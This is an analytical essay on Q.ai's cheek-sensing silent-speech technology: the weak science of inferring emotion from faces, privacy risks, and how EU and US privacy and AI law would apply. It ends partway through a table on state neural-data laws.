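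*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 papers and concluded that people express the same emotion in very different ways, depending on the person, the situation and the culture. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. The review also criticised a common experiment in which people match photographs of posed faces to a short list of emotion words. High agreement in such a test shows that people share an idea of what an angry face looks like, but it doesn't show that people make that face when they are angry.

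*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies that had provoked emotions and recorded people's faces. On a scale where 1 means the predicted expression always appeared with the emotion, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the expression was 0.30, so each accounted for about 9% of the variation in the other.

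Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), however, argue in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur with Predicted Facial Signals* that the same figures show a real link between emotions and facial signals. Both sides can be right, because a link can be too consistent to be chance and still too weak to show what one person feels at one moment. An advertiser comparing the average reactions of 10,000 viewers could make some use of a correlation of 0.30, but a device that reposts something on one person's behalf needs a much stronger one.

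Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue in *Mapping the Passions* that the traditional list of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) is too crude, so its failures don't show that faces are uninformative. In their view, people have dozens of distinguishable emotions and express them through combinations of face, body and voice. This is a serious reply to Barrett and colleagues, but it helps Q.ai less, because Q.ai's sensor records one cheek. To read emotions expressed in these combinations, Q.ai would also need the microphone and probably some knowledge of what the wearer was doing.

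The second assumption, that a scowl rarely has other causes, matters even more for a device worn all day. Suppose a man is angry 5% of the time, and scowls during 30% of his angry minutes and 5% of his other minutes. In 2,000 minutes, he would scowl in 30 of the 100 angry minutes and 95 of the other 1,900. A device that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be right in 30 cases out of 125, or 24%.

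Evidence on whether facial expressions vary by culture is mixed. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. It found that expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of event in different places, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions. This is the best large-scale evidence for regularity outside the laboratory. But the videos show the event, such as a wedding or a sports match, and not what anyone felt, and people everywhere may smile at weddings partly because they are expected to.

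In *The Fear Gasping Face as a Threat Display in a Melanesian Society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) found that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western viewers associate with fear as a sign of anger and threat. The study tested how people interpret a face, not how they look when afraid, so it is stronger evidence that the meaning of an expression differs between cultures than that the facial movements do. A product trained on data labelled by Western viewers would still reflect those viewers' interpretation.

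### Pleasant, unpleasant or just talking

A device might do better if it only tried to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, and electrodes on the face can help with this. Washington State University's *Facial Electromyography (EMG)* describes how electrodes can detect muscle signals too faint for a camera, even when people try to suppress their expressions.

In *Effects of Positive and Negative Affect on Electromyographic Activity over Zygomaticus Major and Corrugator Supercilii*, Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003) recorded the activity of two facial muscles in 68 women as they looked at pictures, listened to sounds and read words chosen to be pleasant or unpleasant. The women also reported how each one made them feel. The corrugator, which draws the eyebrows together, became more active with unpleasant feelings and less active with pleasant ones. The activity of the zygomaticus,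 which pulls up the corner of the mouth, was less closely related to how pleasant the feelings were.

This is a problem for Q.ai because its sensor sits over the less informative muscle, while the more informative one is on the brow. Q.ai also uses the zygomaticus to read speech, so it has to infer both words and mood from the same movements. For example, the lips spread for the vowel in "cheese" much as they do for a smile.

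Software could partly separate expression from speech by timing. A smile can last several seconds, while the movements for individual sounds last a fraction of a second, so the software could treat the slow part of the signal as expression and the fast part as speech. This would miss brief expressions, which the patents treat as most valuable. The software could also identify the words from the sound, predict how the cheek should move for them, and attribute any remaining movement to expression. That would work only when the wearer spoke aloud, and any error in the prediction would be counted as expression.

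What comparable systems can infer depends on how their data are labelled. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe PPGface, which recognises facial expressions without an external camera. This is a reasonable goal because observers can check the answer, but a correct answer does not show whether the wearer felt the matching emotion. A neural network trained on facial movements in video distinguished subtle positive states from subtle negative ones with 76.8% accuracy. Guessing would give 50% if the two labels were equally common.

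In an experiment closer to Q.ai's approach, ten people looked at images or clips intended to make them feel neutral, happy or sad. The researchers used digital image speckle correlation, which despite its name normally tracks the skin's natural texture and doesn't need a laser. They found invisibly small movements that changed with the person's mood, and their classifier predicted the emotions substantially better than Amazon's Rekognition, which judges single pictures.

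That is encouraging evidence that tiny skin movements contain more information than a photograph does. But the study had only ten participants, and they knew that a camera was recording their faces. The researchers also describe the method as inherently free of racial and gender bias, which they could hardly establish with so few people. If each recording is labelled according to what was on the screen, a classifier can score well by recognising the face people make at a sad film, whether or not they feel sad.

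Makers of commercial devices often describe emotion in simpler terms than Q.ai's filings do. The *OCOsense Brochure*, for a pair of sensing glasses, describes the wearer's state on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal. Two scales are easier to test than a list that includes guilt and envy, because the wearer can rate both in a few seconds and the tester can compare the ratings with the device's output. The Emotional AI Lab, which studies such technology, considers inferring emotion from faces highly debatable, particularly when it relies on the six basic emotions.

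Q.ai's software can use the wearer's voice to label speech movements, but nothing similar would label emotions. Someone would have to interrupt the wearer and ask how they feel. Few people would answer more than a handful of times a day, and the question might change their mood.

### A clenched jaw

Suppose a woman reading messages on her phone on a cold station platform clenches her jaw. The sensor may detect this well, since clenching makes the skin at the back of the jaw bulge and stay that way. But she could be angry about a message, concentrating on it, or trying to stop her teeth from chattering.

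The table below uses invented but plausible figures for 1,000 such moments. For simplicity, it gives her only one state at a time.

| Her state | Moments | Share with a clenched jaw | Clenched moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Concentrating | 450 | 30% | 135 |
| Cold | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| None of these | 200 | 5% | 10 |

Her jaw is clenched in 345 of these moments, and she is angry in 20 of those, or about 6%. The chance that she was angry was already 5% before the sensor detected anything, so a clenched jaw is almost no evidence of anger, even though she clenches her jaw fairly often when she is angry.

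Measuring her pulse as well would help. If her pulse is raised in 60% of the angry clenches and only 10% of the others, about 12 angry clenches and 32 or 33 others will come with a raised pulse. The chance that such a clench means anger rises to 27%, so a device that reports anger each time will still be wrong nearly three times out of four. If she has just run for the train, a raised pulse is much weaker evidence of anger.

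The device could also read the message on her phone or check the temperature. If the message were insulting and the day mild, anger would be a much better guess. But most of the evidence would then come from the message, and a person who read it could make the same guess without seeing her face.

A tester could check a pulse reading against an electrocardiogram, but to check this guess, the tester would have to ask her or watch what she did next. She might say that she was only cold because it was true, because she didn't want to discuss the message, or because she hadn't noticed that it annoyed her. A sharp reply to the message might suggest annoyance, but people also send sharp replies when they are cold and in a hurry.

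## The privacy arguments

### Privacy from people nearby

Silent speech would give users some privacy because people nearby could not overhear them. Maizels and colleagues give this as a reason for the invention in the wake-up patent, noting that passers-by easily overhear phone calls in public. Privacy Guides also mentions people who live with family or roommates. *Apple Acquires Q.ai*, a collection of reactions to the purchase, quotes someone who always types requests to AI because other people are usually around. Typing is slower than talking, and silent speech might be both quick and private.

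The sensor should also record very little about other people, since it points at the wearer's cheek from about a centimetre away. By contrast, the cameras in the rumoured AirPods would capture anyone in front of the wearer.

An earphone with Q.ai's sensor could still affect other people's privacy. If it used speech recognition on the other side of a conversation for context, as the patent suggests, the other person might not know that the device was transcribing them.

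People and software can lip-read mouthed words, so a security camera with a clear view of the wearer's face might capture words that nobody heard. Subvocal speech would be much harder to see, though it is unclear whether Q.ai's device can read it.

Silent speech may keep a user's words private from bystanders but not from the device's maker. Suppose a man on a bus mouths a question to an AI assistant about the side effects of an antidepressant. The other passengers learn nothing, but if the assistant runs on a company's servers, the company receives his question, just as it would if he had typed it. Silent speech exposes his words no more than typing does, though people might confide more in a device that makes it so easy. The bigger difference is that a silent-speech device also records the movements of the user's face.

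### From the cheek to a server

In the main design in the wake-up patent, the data pass through three devices:

1. The earphone photographs the laser spots, reduces each picture to a few numbers, and sends the results to a phone over Bluetooth.
2. The phone runs the neural network that turns the numbers into words, then passes the words to other apps, which may record or send them.
3. A server trains the network, sends it to the phone, and updates it from time to time.

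The server stores speckle images together with the words people were saying at the time. It also receives training data from earphones already in use, such as signals recorded while their owners say certain words, possibly some of them silently. The server combines the general data with each owner's own data to find the best network settings for that person.

The patent also allows the earphone to do all the processing itself, which would be the most private option. In Q.ai's later filings, the earphone can instead connect over Wi-Fi to a server that looks up the words.

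Reducing the images to numbers does not protect the wearer's privacy much, because the numbers still contain what the software needs to recognise words. They are also easy to store. Measuring six places on the face 200 times a second produces 1,200 numbers a second. At two bytes each, an hour of measurements takes up 8.6 megabytes. A year of 16-hour days would take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

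TechSpot reports that training data for silent speech barely exists, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to collect such data from customers. The patent does not describe asking users for permission or say how long the server would keep their data. But a patent does not need to cover either, so the omission is not evidence that Q.ai planned to ignore them.

### How Apple handles face data

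Apple has published much more about Face ID. According to Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025), Face ID data never leaves the device, and the phone encrypts it with a key available only to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of its processor. Apple's *Facial matching security* adds that the phone discards each face image as soon as it calculates a mathematical representation from the image.

| Question | Face ID | Q.ai's wake-up patent |
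|---|---|---|
| Where does recognition happen? | On the user's device | On the earphone or phone |
| How does the system adapt to one person? | The device updates its own stored data | A server trains on data from the person's device |
| Does the maker receive the user's data? | No | Yes, in the main design |
| What do apps receive? | Only whether the login succeeded | The words, as text or sound |

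Face ID shows that a device can adapt to its owner without sending anything to a server. If it narrowly fails to recognise someone who then enters the correct passcode, it can use the new view of the face to improve later matches. Apple trained the original networks on over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from people who took part in studies with informed consent. Apple could recruit volunteers for silent speech in the same way, though a network for transcribing speech would probably need more data from each person.

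However, privacy is much easier to protect with Face ID, because it only needs to produce a yes-or-no result for use on the phone itself. People usually dictate words to send them somewhere, so even perfect protection for the facial signal would leave the words exposed to whoever receives them.

Siri is a less reassuring precedent. In 2019, the *Guardian* reported that contractors checking Siri's accuracy had heard private conversations, including medical ones, and that Siri had recorded some of them after activating by mistake. Apple suspended the programme, then made it opt-in and limited the listening to its own employees. It later agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over unintended recordings, without admitting wrongdoing. A silent-speech device that mistook chewing for a command could cause a similar problem.

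Apple also has rules for other companies' apps. Its developer licence agreement defines "Face Data" broadly, as information about human faces that an app gets from a user's device or through Apple's software, so measurements of a moving cheek would probably count. Its *App Review Guidelines* require apps to get consent before collecting user data, to offer an easy way to withdraw it, and to collect only what a task needs. PYMNTS's *Apple Updates App Review Guidelines To Match New Tech* describes an earlier version that banned developers from using Apple's face-mapping tools to identify people or guess their profiles. These rules are fairly strict, but they apply to developers and don't limit what Apple may do.

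Apple has not said where it would process the signal from Q.ai's technology, whether it would keep the signal or train on it, what data apps would receive, or whether the software would look for emotion. Privacy Guides thinks on-device processing would make sense because Face ID works that way. That's a reasonable guess, but Apple has not committed to it.

### Movements people cannot control

People control their words much better than their faces. If a sensor can detect facial movements that its wearer fails to control, and those movements reveal private information, the wearer will give that information away however careful they are.

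Q.ai's technology could plausibly detect facial reactions that people try to suppress. Washington State University describes electrodes that do this, and speckle sensing is also very sensitive, though Q.ai has not published a comparable test. It is more doubtful that these movements reveal much, because a smile or a tense jaw is weak evidence of what someone feels.

That doubt weakens the worry about emotion more than the worry about health. Doctors can diagnose many neurological diseases by other means, so a developer could test Q.ai's proposed monitoring of neuromuscular changes far more easily than software that detects jealousy. If the monitoring worked, an earphone might reveal signs of illness that the wearer hadn't noticed and couldn't hide. Some people would be glad of the warning but might not want anyone else to receive it.

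### Consent to dictation and later uses

Someone who agrees to wear a sensor for dictation may not expect it to do anything else. But Wexler's application covers emotion and vital signs as well as words, so a software update could add a new use without changing the hardware. If the original consent was broadly worded, the company might not ask again.

Developers often find new uses for a sensor. Tel Aviv University's *New technology exposes 'liars' through telltale activation of facial muscles* describes soft electrode stickers with uses such as monitoring sleep at home and diagnosing neurological diseases early. Researchers then tried them as lie detectors. Apple's Face ID camera is a milder example. The iPhone uses it to check whether people are looking at the screen, even if they never set up Face ID, so that it can dim the display or lower the volume of alerts. Users can turn this off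 in the settings.

The attention feature also shows that a second use need not be sinister, since it is useful, Apple has documented it, and users can switch it on or off separately. Apple could treat emotion sensing the same way or, better, leave it off until the user asks for it. The risk is greater if the company has kept old recordings, because it could analyse years of them for emotion or illness before the user hears of the feature. If it deletes the signal after recognising the words, a new use can apply only to future signals, and the company can still ask the user first.

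Privacy Guides calls the emotion feature concerning but points out that cameras can already do something similar. Microphones may soon be able to as well. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) describes a design that estimates emotion from signals such as speech patterns, laughter and sighs. Banning lasers from earphones would therefore not end emotion sensing. But a cheek sensor could record its wearer's face for hours, even in the dark, while most people spend little of the day facing a camera.

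### What happened after Apple bought Emotient

Apple has bought emotion-reading technology before. In January 2016, it confirmed that it had bought Emotient, a San Diego startup whose software inferred emotions from facial expressions. *Apple Acquires Startup That Reads Emotions From Facial Expressions* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that Emotient's main users were advertisers, doctors and retailers, and that Apple's plans were unclear. Emotient had raised $8 million but could not raise more.

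Almost eleven years later, no Apple product is publicly known to use Emotient's technology to tell users or advertisers what someone feels. The closest is probably Animoji, animated characters introduced in 2017 that copy a user's expressions without naming an emotion. Animoji may rely less on Emotient's technology than on that of Faceshift, a facial animation company Apple bought in 2015. When Apple added mood tracking to its Health app in 2023, it asked users to enter their own moods.

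This history shows that Apple can buy a company without continuing to sell its products, but not that Apple lost interest in the technology. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple was working with the University of California, Los Angeles, to find out whether data such as facial expressions could help detect depression. Apple may also have used Emotient's staff or methods in ways that outsiders can't see.

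Emotient is also an imperfect comparison because emotion detection was its whole business, while most of Q.ai's known work is about speech. Apple could ignore the emotion filings and still get the speech technology it paid for. But Apple would already have a sensor on the user's face for another purpose, so adding emotion detection later would cost much less.

### Words people decide not to say

A device that interprets facial movements before the wearer makes a sound may decode a remark that she then decides to keep private. Q.ai's later filings present this early decoding as a benefit. In one version, the earphone plays the words to the wearer before she says them, so that she can change her mind. The filings suggest a lead of at least 20 milliseconds, or at least 350 in some versions. People usually need about 200 milliseconds or more to stop an action they have started, so a lead of 20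 milliseconds would be far too short for her to stop herself from speaking.

Even if the wearer stops in time, the device has already decoded the words. It could delete them at once, and a well-designed one probably would. But companies may be interested in words that people withhold. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013) studied 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% had typed at least one post or comment that they didn't publish. The researchers recorded only that someone had typed something, not what it said. A silent-speech device could follow the same rule, or keep nothing unless the wearer confirmed the message. But people may be less aware of starting to form a word than of typing one, so they may not know there is anything to delete.

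### False inferences and pressure to share

Machines read emotion poorly, and a wrong reading can do harm even though it does not reveal what the person feels. If an earphone wrongly reports that a job applicant is lying, the employer may believe it, and the applicant has no way to prove what she was feeling. Human interviewers misjudge people too, but she can at least ask them for their reasons, while a score of 90 comes with no reasons she could dispute.

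More accurate software would better protect an honest applicant from this harm, but it would also be more likely to expose a panic disorder that someone is hiding. Developers therefore can't solve the whole problem by improving the software.

Even a voluntary system can pressure people to share their data. Suppose an insurer has four customers who will cost it $100, $200, $300 and $400 a year, and charges each the average of $250. It then offers to base a customer's price on her predicted cost if she shares stress readings from an earphone. The two cheapest customers accept. The other two cost an average of $350, so the insurer raises their price to that amount, and the $300 customer now saves money by sharing too. The last customer then pays $400 even if she keeps her readings private. Peppet (2011) describes this process in *Unraveling Privacy*.

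In this example the readings predict costs, which may not be true of stress readings. But the same thing can happen if the insurer only believes they do. Apple could prevent much of this by never producing a report that customers could hand over. Once people can export their own readings, an insurer or employer can ask for them, however well the phone protects the readings from hackers.

### How people view emotion sensing

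Research suggests that many workers would dislike the use of emotion AI at work. In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Some saw possible benefits, such as help with their wellbeing or less biased decisions, but concerns about harm to their jobs, wellbeing and treatment at work outweighed these.

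Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers for *Emotion AI at Work*. The participants saw emotion AI as a deep violation of privacy, and the researchers concluded that workers might fake suitable emotions to keep their real ones private. Both studies concern emotion sensing by employers, so they don't show how people would feel about an earphone that didn't share its readings.

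United Nations University's *Deep Learning AI Improves Facial Movement Tracking* warns of "serious privacy concerns" about a similar device, an ear-worn face tracker from researchers at Cornell and Peking universities. UC Today's *Apple Taps Q.ai Tech* raises the concern that employers could introduce emotion and vital-sign features as part of wellness, accessibility or safety programmes.

### Safeguards and their limits

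Processing the signal on the device would keep recordings of the face off the maker's servers, but the device could still send its conclusions. A conclusion such as "the wearer is anxious" takes up a few bytes and may be more sensitive than the signal it came from.

Deleting the raw signal immediately would prevent the company from analysing it for new purposes later. But the words and any scores would remain, as would the network settings adapted to the wearer. Engineers would also have less data for investigating mistakes. Outside researchers can check what a device transmits more easily than what it deletes, so users would partly have to trust the company that the signal had been deleted.

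A separate permission for emotion would let people dictate without agreeing to have their moods analysed. Apple's guidelines forbid developers from making paid features depend on access to user data, and Apple could follow the same rule. But the permission would control only what the software calculates, and the sensor would still record smiles along with words. People also tend to accept permission requests without reading them.

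iPhones show a green dot when an app is using the camera and an orange one for the microphone. A light on an earphone would be less helpful to the wearer, who can't see her own ear, though it would tell other people that the sensor was on. A sound could tell the wearer. Neither would show whether the software was reading words or estimating her mood.

A physical switch that cut power to the laser would be the most reliable protection. The push-button in the wake-up patent protects less, because the sensor keeps recording the face in idle mode. A power switch would protect everything the sensor can read, but the wearer would have to do without silent speech while the laser was off. Someone who had lost her voice and relied on the device all day could hardly use the switch.

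### Company earphones in a meeting

Suppose a software company gives its staff earphones that can estimate how engaged the wearer is. At first, the earphones only hold back messages while people are concentrating, and the staff like this. A few months later, an update adds a report on how engaged people were in each meeting.

Q.ai's filings suggest that a lack of facial movement may indicate low engagement, and that activity in the muscles that prepare for speech may indicate attention. A designer who spends a budget meeting checking the figures in her head might hardly move her face and score 30 out of 100. A colleague who keeps wanting to interrupt could score higher than someone who is listening carefully. The designer's manager couldn't tell from her score whether she was concentrating or bored.

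Even if the company promises that managers will see only averages, a manager can sometimes work out one person's score. Suppose the report gives an average of 62 for all five people in the meeting and 70 for the four engineers. The five scores add up to 310 (5 × 62) and the engineers' scores to 280 (4 × 70), so the manager can subtract to find that the designer scored 30.

She could refuse to wear the earphones, but she might be the only one to refuse, and her manager could take that as a bad sign too. If she wears them, Roemmich and colleagues' findings suggest she may learn to nod and smile more. Her score would improve while she paid less attention to the budget.

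On-device processing would keep the recordings of an employee's face from her employer, but her manager would still receive the score. Asking for her permission would achieve little if she felt she had to agree. A physical switch would let her stop the sensor, but the report would then show a gap.

Keeping the score on her own phone, with no way for the company to collect it, would help most. The earphones could still hold back her messages, the feature the staff liked. Her manager would lose the meeting report and have to ask her what she thought of the budget.

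## How privacy and AI law applies

A company that scored its designer's engagement in a budget meeting might already be breaking the law in the European Union, but probably not in most of the United States. No known statute mentions speckle or facial skin movements, so lawyers have to fit the signal into categories that legislators wrote for other kinds of data, such as fingerprints, face scans and brain recordings.

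### Biometric data and emotion recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. Its two most relevant definitions here appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Biometric data are personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" relating to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. An emotion recognition system is an AI system "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data.

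Signals from the cheek very probably count as biometric data, because software calculates them from how a particular person's face moves. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list gait, keystrokes, eye tracking and heartbeats as sources of biometric data, whether or not the software identifies anyone. These guidelines are not binding and may change. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission published them on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. No final version is known.

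The second definition depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the maker's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. Patent filings are not on that list, so the mention of emotion in Wexler's abstract would not by itself make an earphone an emotion recognition system. If Apple sold the earphone only for calls and dictation, the law would treat it as a device for those uses, even though the same signal might contain clues to the wearer's mood. That would change if an advertisement said the earphone detects stress.

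### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have to assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the prohibition also protects job applicants and people on probation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

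The ban does not stop a business from analysing its customers' emotions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* warns that such a system can easily capture employees' emotions too, so the business needs safeguards. An employer could not plausibly justify a sensor on an employee's cheek as customer monitoring.

Lawyers can read the ban in two ways, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also mentions intentions. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) and *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024), by the US privacy group EPIC, both apply the full definition to the workplace ban. The narrower reading, limited to emotions, follows the article's wording and has some support in *Recital 44*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction,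 which describes the banned systems as ones that detect a person's "emotional state".

### Notice now, high-risk rules from December 2027

Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally has had to tell the people exposed to it. The notice must come no later than their first exposure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that giving notice does not make a banned use lawful, so a sign on the meeting-room door would not make the engagement report legal.

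This duty to notify falls on the "deployer", a term that excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A woman who checks her own mood with her own earphones is therefore not a deployer. It is less clear whether Apple would be one. If the software ran on Apple's servers, Apple might be using the system under its own authority, which would make it a deployer, but if everything ran on her phone, Apple could argue that it had only supplied a product.

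Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is generally high-risk. Its maker has to manage risks, document the system, use suitable training data, provide for human oversight and have the system assessed for compliance with these rules before selling it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It did not change the definitions of biometric data and emotion recognition, the workplace ban or the duty to inform people.

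The delay was mainly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

The new date could matter to Apple because of an exemption for older products. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk product before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Gurman expects Apple's glasses to start shipping before the end of 2027. If they went on sale that November with a mood monitor, Apple could keep selling that model under the exemption. If Apple instead added the mood monitor through a software update in 2028, it would probably lose the exemption. The workplace ban would apply in either case.

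### Dictation, intention and engagement under the AI Act

Silent dictation is the easiest of Q.ai's functions to classify. It uses biometric data, but its purpose is to identify the words the wearer mouthed. Mouthing "call my sister" expresses an intention, as does saying it to Siri, but if that were enough to meet the definition of an emotion recognition system, every voice assistant would be one. Dictation therefore falls outside the definition unless the software also uses the cheek signal to judge mood, for instance to choose an emoji.

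Whisper detection should also fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Recital 18 excludes the mere detection of "readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", and its examples include a raised voice and whispering, according to the copy published by DATUREX.

Detecting an intention to speak is a harder case to classify. Read literally, the definition covers a device designed to do this, because the device infers an intention. In its draft guidelines, the Commission favours a broad reading of "emotions or intentions" and warns makers not to avoid the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude". Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes this warning and expects consequences for makers of smart devices. Apple might therefore gain little by renaming the feature "speech onset detection".

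On a narrower reading, the device detects the start of a movement, not a state of mind. When someone closes their lips to say "pen", the software only needs to predict that sound will follow. All the examples in recital 18 are emotions, which suggests legislators were not thinking of microphones that turn on just before speech. But Apple could not rely on the exclusion for readily apparent movements when the skin movements are too small to see.

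The narrower reading makes more sense for a feature that only switches on a microphone. Otherwise a noise-cancelling headset would become high-risk in December 2027, and if the workplace ban also covers intentions, the headset would already be illegal in offices. Legislators probably did not want that. The argument is much weaker if the software tells a manager that an employee wanted to interrupt, because its purpose is then to report her intention.

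Engagement scoring probably comes closest to the ban. An employer could argue that attention is a mental activity, like arithmetic, rather than an emotion. It could also note that the Act excludes physical states such as fatigue, and that the draft guidelines allow cars to monitor whether drivers are losing focus. But the guidelines explain this example by treating drowsiness and sudden illness as physical states, and that reasoning does not cover an employee who is bored.

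Another example in the guidelines, a smartwatch that tells its wearer whether she is sad, curious, happy or bored, is much closer to Q.ai's earphones. The guidelines treat it as high-risk even if nobody else sees the result. Heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicted that this example would cause discussion in the wearables industry. If boredom counts as an emotion, an engagement score that falls when people are bored is hard to distinguish from emotion recognition, and Q.ai's own example combines engagement with anxiety.

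For the company in the meeting example, the report to managers would therefore probably be illegal. The feature that holds back messages might be illegal too, since it makes the same inference at work, and the Act has no exception for features that employees like. A version that used only the calendar and typing activity might not be safer, because the draft guidelines count keystrokes as biometric data when software uses them to infer emotion.

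An engagement system outside work and education would very likely fall under the high-risk rules. The Act exempts some systems that perform minor tasks, but never those that profile people. The draft guidelines define profiling as automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or performance, which an engagement score is designed to do.

The rules treat some of Q.ai's other functions differently. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page places unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank outside the high-risk category, but it classifies software as high-risk if it infers early disease from how patients walk and sorts them into groups. Q.ai's proposed monitoring of neuromuscular changes could also be high-risk if it sorted wearers by signs of illness. The rules might cover part of what a mood-copying avatar does. Showing a smile when the wearer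 visibly smiles only requires detecting the expression, while turning the avatar blue because she seems sad requires inferring an emotion.

### When EU data protection law requires explicit consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act and covers personal data whether or not a company uses AI. It gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health data and any biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A company generally may not process these data without an exception, which for a consumer product is most likely to be explicit consent.

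The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, covering only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Cheek-movement data that an earphone uses only to recognise words are therefore personal data, but not special-category data on biometric grounds. They become special-category data if the earphone uses them to confirm who is wearing it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an exception for identity checks in which the user alone controls the biometric data or the means of checking them. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

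Under the GDPR, health data cover physical and mental health, and the regulation's introduction includes information about a person's physiological state. A pulse reading therefore almost certainly qualifies, as does a warning about a neurological disease. It is less certain whether a momentary mood does. One interpretation is that a record such as "sad at 3 p.m." is not health data, because everyone is sometimes sad. Another is that each record counts, because a year of them could indicate depression.

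Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support the broader reading. In 2022, the court considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations, including their partners' names, online. It held that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal a sensitive fact only by deduction, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. So a company could not avoid the rule by arguing that its emotion software is often wrong.

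The words themselves can also be health data, as with the question about an antidepressant that the man on the bus mouthed.

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Explicit consent also requires an express statement, such as ticking a box beside a sentence that names the purpose. Putting in the earphone would not count as explicit consent, and agreeing to dictation would not cover a later emotion feature. Employers would find it especially hard to get valid consent, because staff who depend on them for a salary may not feel free to refuse.

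Processing everything on the phone would help Apple legally, but EU privacy rules might still apply. A person's purely private use of a device is outside the GDPR, and a maker that never receives the data can argue that it isn't responsible for processing them. But the EU's separate ePrivacy rules require a company to get consent before accessing information on a user's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Under these rules, Apple should need consent to read cheek movements to choose an advertisement, but not to transcribe a message.

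### Is speckle a "scan of face geometry"?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the state law companies fear most is probably Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Under the act, a private company must explain in writing what biometric identifier it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which may be electronic, before collecting it. People can sue without waiting for a regulator and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

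The identifiers listed in the law are a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, and a scan of hand or face geometry. Silent speech contains no voice, so the cheek signal is unlikely to be a voiceprint, although the company might need to make a voiceprint to synthesize a copy of the wearer's voice. The main question is whether reading speckle from the face counts as scanning face geometry, and no court is known to have decided it.

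A claimant could argue that the device scans the face with a grid of laser spots. Speckle changes when the skin tilts, so many spots together show how the shape of the cheek is changing. Apple could reply that face geometry means lasting features, such as the distance between the eyes, and that the method in Q.ai's wake-up patent reduces each spot to an average brightness without calculating any shape. Apple's reading seems somewhat better for dictation, but the claimant would have a stronger case against a login that compares stored patterns across the cheek.

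In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that data from a man's face were not a biometric identifier because they could not identify him. He did not use Facebook, and sued because the company had processed his face in photographs that friends uploaded. A claimant in another court could still point out that the Illinois statute mentions use for identification only in its definition of "biometric information", not in its list of identifiers. *Zellmer* is also harder for Apple to rely on because Q.ai's patents describe identifying people from their facial skin movements.

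Apple's strongest defence might be to store the data on users' own devices. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a lawsuit over Touch ID and Face ID because users controlled the data and stored it on their own devices, so Apple neither possessed nor collected it. An earphone that worked the same way would probably benefit from that decision, but the main design in the wake-up patent would not, because it sends users' signals to a server for training.

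### Neural data in four states

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have added neural data to their privacy laws. Q.ai's signal can be compared to neural data because the company describes it in its filings as neuromuscular activity. To move the cheek, the brain (part of the central nervous system) sends a command along the facial nerve (part of the peripheral nervous system), which activates a muscle that pulls on the skin. The sensor measures only the skin.

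| State | In force since | Nervous system covered | Treatment of indirect data | Speckle from the cheek | Electrodes on the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Not mentioned | Arguable | Probably covered |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes data inferred from nonneural information | Probably outside | Arguable |
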